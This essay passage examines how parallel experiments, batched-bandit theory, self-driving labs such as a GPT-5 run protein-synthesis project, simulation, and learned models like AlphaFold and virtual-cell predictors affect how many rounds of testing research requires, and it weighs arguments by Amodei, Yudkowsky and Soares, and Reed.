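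Even this is optimistic, because it assumes she can list every possible result beforehand and set up the later experiments without material from the earlier ones. A surprising result often leads to an experiment that nobody had thought of, so it couldn't have been included in the parallel tests.

Accurate predictions greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the chemist can predict each result correctly 90% of the time, she can run ten tests along the path she expects, and on average about 6.5 of them will be useful. Covering that many steps without predictions would take roughly 90 tests. If her guesses are no better than coin flips, the same ten tests cover only about two steps.

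### Asking several questions in one round

Many real experiments fall between these two cases. A biologist might want to know whether raising the temperature, sugar level or oxygen level increases the yield of a cell culture. In a *factorial design*, she grows all eight combinations of high and low settings at once. To find the effect of temperature, she compares the average yield of the four warm cultures with that of the four cool ones. She does the same for sugar and oxygen, so she uses every culture to answer all three questions. She can also see *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

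The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so 20 factors would need more than a million cultures. Researchers usually run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead, which works well if the interactions are small. If they are large, the results can be badly misleading. Suppose warmth and sugar together raise the yield from 10 grams to 20, neither has any effect alone, and oxygen has no effect. The biologist runs four of the eight combinations.

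| Culture | Warmth | Sugar | Oxygen | Yield (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | High | 10 |
| 2 | High | Low | Low | 10 |
| 3 | Low | High | Low | 10 |
| 4 | High | High | High | 20 |

For each of the three factors, the two cultures with the high setting average 15 grams and the two with the low setting average 10, so oxygen looks just as useful as warmth and sugar. The other four combinations would reveal the mistake, but if she runs them only once she suspects it, she has to wait for a second round.

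A pooled genetic screen can test all of the roughly 20,000 human genes in a single large culture, in about the time it would take to test one gene. Biologists switch off a different gene in each cell, and a short DNA tag in the cell identifies that gene. They add a drug, wait two or three weeks, and count the remaining tags. If a gene's tag has become rare, the cells probably needed that gene to survive the drug.

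Interactions between genes limit this method too, because there are about 200 million pairs of human genes. If a reliable count needs 500 cells for each gene or pair, testing every gene singly takes 10 million cells and testing every pair takes 100 billion. The method also works only for effects that biologists can detect cell by cell, such as survival or a fluorescent glow. They can't tell from a flask of cells whether a gene affects a mouse's memory, for example.

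### How few rounds are enough

Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how much a searcher loses by having only a few rounds. Much of this theory concerns a problem called the *multi-armed bandit*. In a medical example, doctors have K treatments and T patients, and each patient gets one treatment. The doctors don't know the average benefit of each treatment. Their *regret* is the total benefit they lose compared with giving everyone the best treatment from the start.

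If the doctors see each patient's result before treating the next, they can keep their regret to about √(KT) even in the worst case. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how close doctors can get if they must treat patients in M batches. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest regret they can guarantee is

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table shows the part of this that depends on T, for a million patients.

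| Batches (M) | Power of T | Result for a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| One patient at a time | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Adding a second batch helps by far the most, and after four or five there is little to gain. The number of batches needed grows like log log T, where T is the number of patients, so going from a million patients to a trillion adds only about one batch.

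In this method, the doctors divide every batch except the last equally among the remaining treatments, and after each batch they drop any treatment that is clearly worse than the best. Everyone in the last batch gets the treatment that has done best so far. With three batches and a million patients, the first batch would end after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000 in total, if constant factors are ignored. Choosing the batch sizes along the way, based on the results, works hardly any better than fixing them beforehand.

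Four or five batches are too few by some standards. If the best treatment beats the others by a fixed margin, doctors who learn from every patient can achieve a regret that grows only like log T, which is much better than √(KT). Matching this takes about log T batches, or very roughly 14 for a million patients. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), using more batches than that, or even treating patients one at a time, reduces the regret by no more than a constant factor. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which analysed the case of two treatments, notes that clinical practice often has far fewer batches than log T. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that when doctors can predict a treatment's benefit from known features, no method with only one or two batches can achieve the best possible long-run regret.

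A laboratory screening chemicals usually needs only to find the best one, however bad the rejected ones are. This problem is known as *best-arm identification*. A single large batch can solve it, and extra rounds mainly save tests. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates and can run 10,000 tests per round. It tests each candidate 10 times, then the best 100 candidates 100 times each, then the best 10 candidates 1,000 times each. After three rounds and 30,000 tests, each finalist has 1,110 results. Testing every candidate that thoroughly in a single round would take 1.11 million tests, or 37 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because the best candidate might have bad luck in the first round and be dropped. Gao and colleagues note that, in earlier work on this problem, the chance of error falls faster than any fixed power of the number of tests.

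These results assume that the full list of candidates is known from the start, that each candidate's average performance never changes, and that each result is independent of the others, with random noise of a known size. The problems they cover are noisier versions of the search for a contaminated sample, so it makes sense that a few rounds can accomplish a lot. The fixed list is the most important assumption for research, because the theory doesn't cover a project in which each discovery suggests new candidates to make.

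The results for *convex optimization* are much less encouraging. The task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by measuring its height at chosen points. With two coordinates, a searcher could measure a fine grid of points in one round. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, consider surfaces with a very large number of coordinates, n. The searcher can measure a huge number of points per round, but that number may grow only as a fixed power of n, not exponentially. They proved that for up to about n^(1/3) rounds, no method guarantees faster progress than measuring a single point per round. After r rounds the error can still be about 1/(2√(r+1)) of the surface's overall scale, so cutting the error from 10% to 5% means going from 24 rounds to 99.

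The proof uses a surface that resembles the branching path. It splits the coordinates into r + 1 blocks, each with a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs. Until the searcher has found the pattern in the first block, almost every measurement depends on that block alone and reveals nothing about the second. The same is true of the second block and the third, and so on. She can therefore learn about only one block per round, and after r rounds one pattern is still unknown. Extra measurements barely help because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the block. Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994. Their surfaces have sharp creases, but *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends the limits to smooth ones.

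Parallel experiments may still help substantially in a laboratory, because the theorem is about the worst possible surface and a searcher who knows nothing about it except what she measures. The theorem also needs an enormous number of coordinates. With 24 rounds, its lower limit on the error rises above zero only at roughly 17 million coordinates, and with 99 rounds only at nearly two billion. A large neural network has that many adjustable numbers, but a chemical recipe might have 20.

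Balkanski and Singer point out cases where parallel work does help, such as surfaces with few coordinates. It also helps when choosing a set of items, such as sensor locations, where each new item adds less as the set grows. Methods from 2018 find a good set from n items in about log n rounds, while earlier methods needed a number of rounds proportional to n. For 1,000 items, that means roughly ten rounds instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

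### Counting experiments instead of days

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Researchers often measure its benefit by an *acceleration factor*, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach some result divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published values and found a median of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

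The reference method was usually random sampling, which is easy to beat. Only seven of the 33 factors listed come from physical experiments, and most of the others come from replaying old data. Comparisons with people are rarer and less favorable to the software. In one simple task, finding the best temperature for a synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. In another, 50 expert chemists got better yields than the software in their first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists managed.

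The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, so it can be a poor guide to how many days a search takes. Suppose random sampling needs 120 experiments, adaptive software needs 20 (an acceleration factor of 6), and each experiment takes a day. In a laboratory that can run only one experiment at a time, the software finishes in 20 days instead of 120. But random experiments don't depend on each other, so a laboratory with 120 reactors could run them all in one day, while the software would still need 20 days if it waited for each result.

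Random sampling can work well when a laboratory has enough capacity. By Adesiji and colleagues' formula, 69 random tests have an even chance of including one from the top 1% of all possibilities, and 693 have the same chance of including one from the top 0.1%. They also found that the advantage of adaptive choice peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then declines, since a laboratory that will test most of the possibilities anyway gains little from choosing the order. However, the acceleration factor tends to be larger when there are more settings, which is also when testing most of the possibilities is infeasible.

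Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023) tested different batch sizes with real robots in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*. The robots mixed four dyes to match a shade of grey, making 128 samples in batches of 1 to 64. Smaller batches generally gave a closer match but took longer. With one sample per batch, the run took 8 hours and 12 minutes, including about three hours carrying the plate between the mixing robot and the camera. Larger batches need fewer of those trips. The results point in the expected direction, but the evidence is thin because each batch size had only one run and the results partly depended on lucky first guesses.

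How much time a batch saves also depends on which step is slow. In *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, Slautin and Kalinin (2026) simulated a search in which a laboratory makes 15 alloys on one strip and then measures them one after another. If making the strip takes ten hours and each measurement takes one, the batch takes 25 hours, compared with 165 hours for making and measuring 15 alloys separately. If making the strip takes one hour and each measurement takes ten, the batch takes 151 hours and saves less than a tenth of the time. In the simulations, batches did better only when they cut the time per alloy to less than about 60% to 70% of what it took to make and measure one alloy at a time. Otherwise, it was better to work one at a time and use each result to choose the next alloy.

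### Six rounds in six months

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a much larger project. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making protein in a cell-free system. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and the robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

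Over six rounds, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates, which match Smith and colleagues' totals for the whole six months. The cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
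| 1 | 146 | No earlier data; staff changed some ingredients so that robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, data-analysis tools, the previous record-holder's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Little except more results |
| 6 | 128 | A different way of selecting GPT-5's designs |

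The last three rounds took two of the six months, or about 20 days each, which leaves about 40 days for each of the first three. Very little of this time was spent waiting on biology. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, and occasionally for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, about 3% of the six months.

Smith and colleagues don't break down the other 97%, but they describe plenty of work that could account for it. Staff grew bacteria and broke them up for the extract, had an outside company make the DNA, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. They also found suppliers for the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, fixed dispensing problems, and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. In each round, dozens of plates had to pass through the same machines. A model that thought 100 times faster would probably have saved very little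 time, but better-organised supplies and more robots might have saved months.

Parallel testing still made an enormous difference. Incubating 29,527 mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years.

People also made most of the larger decisions. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that the two companies had chosen the problem, the goal and the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots.

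The baseline was a recipe that Michael Jewett's laboratory published in August 2025 after testing 1,231 mixtures. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices for both recipes but took the older recipe's yield from its published results, so the comparison is between measurements in different laboratories. The project tested about 24 times as many mixtures as Jewett's laboratory and found a recipe that was 40% cheaper, which Jewett described as "broadly similar" to his own. The improvement is useful, but the result suggests that extra tests brought diminishing returns.

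GPT-5's share of the improvement is also unclear. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the model got Jewett's paper and new tools at the same time as the laboratory got better DNA and cell extract. As with the four cultures, several things changed together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. GPT-5 does deserve some credit because, before it saw the paper, it had suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with a cheaper one, a swap central to Jewett's own recipe. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only one protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 others, it produced detectable amounts of six in a standard laboratory test.

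The cost per gram fell in every round, including the fifth, when little had changed except the data. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was learning from the results, although nobody ran all 480 plates in one batch for comparison. Other systems may not learn from their results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which language models often chose the same experiments even after the researchers had shuffled the results. Extra rounds waste time for a system like that, so it might as well run everything in one batch.

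### Experiments of different lengths

Experiments in a batch often take different amounts of time. If nine take a day and the tenth takes ten days, a laboratory that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its equipment idle for nine days. *Asynchronous* methods avoid this by choosing a new experiment whenever one finishes, but the software has to choose without knowing the results of the experiments still running. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a project on laser materials in which the software temporarily filled in plausible results for unfinished experiments, then updated its choices when the real results arrived. Asynchronous methods are still less common in materials laboratories than waiting for the whole batch.

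A laboratory can also learn from an experiment before it ends. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) presents a method that uses measurements taken partway through a multi-stage experiment to decide what to do next. Across a wide range of scenarios, this method found good solutions sooner than an approach that used only the final result.

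Software can also plan around how long experiments take. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) includes an exchange from a chemistry laboratory on the evening of 26 July 2026, in which an operator asked an AI agent how many experiments it could finish by 8:30 the next morning. Recent runs had taken 39 to 60 minutes, and just under 11 hours remained. The agent estimated 11 to 13 experiments if everything went well, but considered 8 to 10 more realistic because some measurements might need repeating. It recommended starting with five and reviewing the results at two or three in the morning.

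*Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) addresses a harder scheduling problem at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The robots there make metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals full of tiny pores. Dispensing the ingredients takes a minute, the reaction takes between half an hour and two days, and drying takes a day. Each wash cycle includes a day of standing. Up to four samples can share a heating block, but only if they react at the same temperature and finish at the same time. The centrifuge holds six samples, and samples can't be added while it is spinning.

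The scheduler looks for the order of work that finishes all the samples soonest. It took 28 seconds to plan a batch of 16. In a second example, the first results come in after about four and a half days and the AI requests eight more samples. The scheduler took 1.4 seconds to fit them around the unfinished work. Scheduling this way keeps the equipment busy and finishes the whole set sooner, but it can't make any single sample dry faster.

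McDannald and colleagues have not worked out how many samples to start at once. Starting 24 instead of 8 produces data faster, but the software has to choose the extra 16 with less information, so they are likely to be less useful. They may also delay the next batch. The best number depends on what each sample is likely to reveal and what else is in the queue, and it may change as the project goes on. Recalculating the schedule for every possible set of samples quickly becomes too much computation, even for a platform with only eight heating blocks.

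## Simulation and reasoning in place of experiments

A project can save rounds of testing by simulating some experiments on a computer or by working out their results from what people already know. Unlike better scheduling of batches, this also reduces the number of tests the laboratory has to run. If half-day simulations could replace eight of the ten three-week rounds in the first worked example, the waiting would fall from 30 weeks to about six and a half.

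### What a simulation needs

A simulation starts from a description of how things are now and applies rules to calculate what happens next. Before people can rely on it in place of a test, they need to know the rules, measure the quantities that go into them, and have enough computing power. They also need to check its results against real tests under conditions like those in which they plan to use it.

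Physicists have known the equations for airflow over a wing since the 1840s, and the density and viscosity of air are easy to measure, but simulating the flow in full takes too much computation. Turbulent air contains eddies ranging in size from metres to fractions of a millimetre, and simulating all of them takes roughly eight times as much work when the same wing moves twice as fast. Nobody has enough computing power to do this for a whole airliner, so engineers estimate the average effect of the small eddies using formulas whose constants come from experiments. These formulas work well in cruising flight but much less well near a stall, so good agreement with tests at cruising speed is weak evidence that they are accurate near a stall.

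Even so, computed airflow has replaced a lot of wind-tunnel work. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. As Kelly objects, people still have to check simulations against the real thing, but checking a few good designs took far fewer tests than searching for them in the tunnel. In 2009 one such check, which bent the wings of a full-size 787, revealed damage where they join the body. Boeing's structural models had not predicted the damage, and repairing it delayed the first flight by about six months.

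Nuclear weapons are probably the most demanding case. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Its laboratories now use simulations and smaller experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether the weapons would still work. The simulations draw heavily on measurements from the old tests, so they are good evidence that computers can replace further tests of familiar designs, but not that computers could have replaced the first thousand tests. The laboratories also needed new measurements, because nobody knew how plutonium changes over many decades. Scientists got some of the answer early by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium to samples, which made them age more than ten times as quickly.

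Robot software trained in simulation can perform much worse in the real world. In 2018 OpenAI trained software to turn a block in a robotic hand to one requested position after another. The software practised only in simulation, where it got through about 100 years of experience in 50 hours. OpenAI randomly varied the friction, weights and other properties so that the software could not depend on any exact value. In simulation, the median run reached 50 successful turns, where the researchers stopped counting. On the real hand, the median was 13, still a good result for software that had never practised on one. Software trained without the random variation had a median of zero on the real hand.

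### A millisecond that takes six days

A simulation can be much slower than the process it simulates. *Molecular dynamics* calculates how the atoms in a molecule move. At each step the computer works out the force on every atom and then moves each one slightly, which changes the forces for the next step. Each step must be short enough to follow the fastest vibrations, so it usually covers about 2 femtoseconds (2 millionths of a billionth of a second). Simulating one millisecond of movement therefore takes 5 × 10^11 steps, one after another.

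| Time simulated | Successive steps | Wall-clock time at one microsecond per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 500,000 | Half a second |
| 1 microsecond | 5 × 10^8 | 8 minutes |
| 1 millisecond | 5 × 10^11 | 5.8 days |
| 1 second | 5 × 10^14 | 16 years |

Anton 3, a supercomputer built for this purpose, takes roughly a microsecond per step to simulate a small protein. A good graphics card is a hundred or more times slower. Even on Anton 3, the simulation runs hundreds of millions of times slower than the protein itself, and many proteins take between a millisecond and a few seconds to fold into their working shape. Extra processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but the steps still form the kind of critical path Sandberg describes, because the processors have to exchange results before the next step begins. As processors are added, that exchange soon takes most of the time.

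Researchers can sometimes get around this by running many short simulations. Suppose a protein stays unfolded for a millisecond on average and then folds in a single sudden jump. A thousand runs of 10 microseconds each would catch about ten jumps, and each run would take under an hour and a half at Anton's speed. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers, relies on this idea. But if the protein has to pass through several slow stages, no short run will capture the whole process. Researchers then have to start new runs from the shapes that earlier runs reached, so each round of simulation has to wait for the previous one.

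### Learning the answer without following the steps

AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the steps of folding. It learned from known examples how a protein's sequence relates to its shape, and it takes minutes or hours to make a prediction for a new protein. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose structures nobody had yet published, its median score was about 92 out of 100. It doesn't show how the protein folds or how long that takes.

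AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out and deposited in a public archive since 1971. It also used large databases of related protein sequences from many species. At a commonly quoted estimate of $100,000 per structure, the structures cost about $17 billion. A learned model like this saves later researchers from waiting on experiments, but only because earlier researchers spent decades producing the data it learned from.

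Several groups are trying to do the same for whole cells. A *virtual cell* model predicts how the activity of thousands of genes will change when someone adds a drug or turns one gene up or down. If it worked well enough, researchers could skip many experiments that now require growing cells for weeks.

Early results were discouraging. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods. They used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. One crude method combined the two single-gene effects, so if one gene doubled the activity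 of some third gene and the other tripled it, the prediction was a sixfold increase. All seven models had larger errors than this method.

For genes missing from the training data, none of the tested models consistently beat a method that always predicted the average result of the other experiments. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Training on millions of unaltered cells helped only a little. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) found that averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

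The comparison depends a lot on the measure used to score the predictions. A 2025 workshop presentation from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) cites a preprint by Miller and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion, that deep-learning models do beat uninformative methods if the measure reliably distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open.

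*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same predictions can score well on one measure and poorly on another. When the models predicted responses in cells from new donors, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was above 0.9, but the score for picking out the 50 most affected genes was only about 0.35. With new drugs, two of the models got the direction of change right about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were on average less than 30% of the real size. A researcher could use predictions like these to decide which drug to test first, but would still need to run the test.

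Models predict worst on unfamiliar types of cells, which is often where researchers would most like to avoid an experiment. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that none consistently generalized from one cell type to another.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest on this kind of prediction. In the first year, almost all the models had a larger average error than a simple baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scoring didn't penalise teams for falling below the baseline, and they concentrated on the other two measures, where they improved considerably. The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*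 (2026), teams had to predict the effects of altering cells in six cell lines after seeing only unaltered cells from those lines.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results of the Arc virtual cell contest, in which models predicted how cells respond when a gene is turned down. The five best teams all started with data from real experiments on other cells and adjusted it to fit the new ones. Public data from other cell lines already existed for 298 of the 300 genes in the test. The models were good at carrying over what different cells have in common but poor at predicting what is particular to each. When the same gene was turned down in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten leading models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Turning down a gene typically caused clear changes in the activity of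 22 to 44 others, but the winning model typically predicted about 500.

The sequencing company Illumina won, and credits both its algorithm and its own experiments on more than 200 cell lines. It finished well ahead of the second-placed team, two independent researchers who used only public data. More experiments probably lead to better predictions, though one contest can't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Biohub (2026), a research organisation putting $500 million into this work, says an accurate model of the cell will need orders of magnitude more data than exists now. Researchers still have to grow the cells, but they can run many virtual-cell experiments in parallel, so collecting the data may take much less time than the half-century it took for AlphaFold.

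### The limit from chaos

Some processes are hard to predict even when people know the rules perfectly. In a *chaotic* system, two starting states that are almost identical soon lead to very different outcomes, because small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ, then after a time t the forecast is off by about δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can accept. This happens after

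t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately divides δ by a million but adds only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to the length of the forecast. That is the time an error takes to double about 20 times. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, the better measurement would add 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

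Amodei gives the example of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, and thinks even an extremely powerful AI could forecast their motion only slightly further ahead than people can today. The formula supports him, but how much the limit matters depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. The limit doesn't affect planning for a mission to Saturn, because errors in the planets' positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Measuring those positions a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by some 69 million years.

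People also often don't need an exact forecast. The eddies behind a wing are chaotic, but their average effect on lift is steady enough for engineers to calculate. A pilot doesn't need to predict each gust an hour ahead, because she can correct for it when it comes. For each correction she has to wait to see what the air does, but only for a fraction of a second. Chaos is a serious obstacle only when a plan depends on one particular outcome far ahead and nobody can adjust the plan along the way.

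### How a better reasoner might need fewer tests

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence could still replace many experiments, because a sufficiently good reasoner would often realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. They mention robots that learn in simulation as a modern example. When the old data isn't enough, the reasoner could look for a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests instead of a slow, reliable one.

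The last of these works well if the tests make independent mistakes. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs 25 of them at once and goes with the majority, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if the tests share a flaw, repeating them won't correct it. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats would have looked good however many times doctors counted the beats, because the mistake was assuming that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths.

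Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running several tests at once, even if their effects mix, and using plentiful reasoning to separate the results. The pooled and factorial experiments described earlier already do this. They also propose building tools that make later tests faster, such as a bacterium that responds to radio signals, which an AI could direct without waiting for people to carry out instructions. That would shorten many later rounds of testing, but designing the bacterium would presumably take quite a few rounds first, and biologists are far from being able to make one.

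Their boldest suggestion is to skip the test. The reasoner takes its ten best guesses about how the world works and builds a device that will work whichever of them is true. For example, they say that early GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. The test satellite launched in 1977 actually had a correction that engineers could switch on, which served much the same purpose. Without the correction, the clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day, enough to throw distances off by 11 kilometres.

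This works when one device can cover all the guesses without too much expense or risk. A switch on a satellite is cheap, but giving a patient ten drugs because one of them might work could be dangerous. The right answer also has to be among the guesses. If ten guesses include it 90% of the time, a project that depends on ten separate decisions of this kind will have the right answer covered for every decision only about 35% of the time.

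Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers already think more when tests are harder to run. Programmers constantly run code that doesn't quite work, because trying it is quick and easy, while the builders of a space probe put great effort into getting it right before launch. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 components or mechanisms whose failure could have ended the mission, and it unfolded correctly at its first attempt in space. But in place of a trial run in space, engineers had spent years running many smaller tests on the ground, and in 2018 one of those tests shook fasteners loose from the cover of the telescope's sunshield.

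### Einstein and the planet Mercury

The main historical example in If Anyone Builds It is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers tested it on new data in May 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measured how far the Sun's gravity had bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this took eight years but held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. (Eight years fits Einstein's first prediction of the effect, in 1911. He finished the theory in November 1915, so the finished version waited three and a half.)

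The evidence Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and by the 1880s astronomers knew that it moved about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gives 43, with no adjustable number that he could have chosen to make it fit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists discount such matches mainly to guard against bias and cheating, since people who already know the answer can shape a theory around it. A reasoner without those weaknesses could give old data its full weight.

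This argument seems right for general relativity, because Mercury's orbit gave at least as much reason to believe the theory in 1915 as the eclipse did in 1919. The eclipse results were less precise than the figures for Mercury. The predicted bending was about 1.75 arcseconds, and the two main measurements were 1.98 and 1.61. A third instrument gave 0.93, which the astronomers set aside because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted its mirror.

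In 1911, Einstein predicted only half the correct value for how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, because he had not yet worked out that gravity bends space as well as affecting time. A German expedition tried to measure the bending during a 1914 eclipse, which would have contradicted him, but the outbreak of the First World War prevented it. His 1913 version of the theory gave 18 arcseconds per century for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, instead of the observed 43. He corrected both mistakes without any new measurements, which strongly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. He took eight years from his first idea in 1907, nearly all of it thinking, so a mind 100 times faster might have needed a month. But he also had Mercury's orbit to check his theory against, and astronomers had taken about two centuries to collect that data.

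Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner, for instance by comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. They add that this assumes the civilisation already had spaceflight. In 1915 the test would have had to wait for someone to develop rockets.

### Whether the data already contain the answer

Old data was enough for general relativity because no other proposed theory fitted it without adjustment. Often, though, several explanations fit the data equally well. Suppose a company has tested a drug at doses of zero and 10 milligrams, and only the higher dose helped. The benefit might rise steadily with the dose, or it might appear suddenly at 8 milligrams. Reasoning from those two results alone can't settle whether 5 milligrams will help. Someone who knows how the drug works in the body might be able to tell, but only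 because of what other experiments have shown.

Amodei makes this point about particle physics, where physicists have plenty of clever theories and too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but their theory didn't predict its mass, and physicists found it only in 2012, after building a far more powerful collider. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that better reasoners would have designed the collider faster and learned more from earlier machines. That might have saved many years, but physicists would still have needed an experiment to confirm that the particle exists.

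His other point, about intrinsic complexity, covers two problems. Chaos makes some outcomes unpredictable however much anyone measures. In biology, the more common problem is that many parts affect one another and researchers have measured only some of them. Suppose a cell's behaviour depends on 100 unknown reaction rates, and existing experiments have determined 20 independent combinations of them. In the simplest case, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the rates, at least 80 combinations remain undetermined, and a better reasoner can't calculate them from those measurements. It could use general chemistry to rule out many values, and it could design one large experiment that measures most of the rest at once. R would then fall from dozens of rounds to a few.

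The two sides are closer than they sound. Amodei expects intelligence to lead to better experimental methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of brilliant minds would sometimes wait for results. They differ in any particular case over how far the existing data already narrow down the answer. The data left one serious candidate for a theory of gravity in 1915, but hardly narrowed down the mass of the Higgs boson in 1964. The 2026 contest suggests that cell biology is currently somewhere in between, since data from one kind of cell give a useful but often wrong guess about another. Nobody can say how much a much better reasoner could improve on those guesses, because the contest tested only today's models.

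### Whether skill needs practice in the world

A different argument concerns skills such as negotiating or running a company, where knowing the facts may not be enough. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most tasks the only source of practice is slow, successive contact with the real world. In his view, AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would get better at their own tests without getting much better at anything else. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.)

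He gives two main reasons. The first is that most of the data doesn't exist. The internet holds a huge amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to learning chess by reading commentary instead of playing games. More efficient learning wouldn't help without relevant data.

The second is that a simulation can't fill the gap if its builders don't know what counts as success. Reed says that even in programming, the software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a standard test. In business, success depends on the preferences of millions of customers, some of which don't exist until people see the product. Reed also says he spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, and the plan is useless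 within minutes of the start.

Reed admits that some of this is speculative, and his argument is much stronger for some skills than for others. Practice in simulation works very well where the rules are known and a computer can determine the winner. AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind system, became stronger than any human Go player in 2017 by playing only against itself. The robotic hand is an intermediate case between Go and business, because its simulation was wrong in many details but close enough for much of the skill to carry over.

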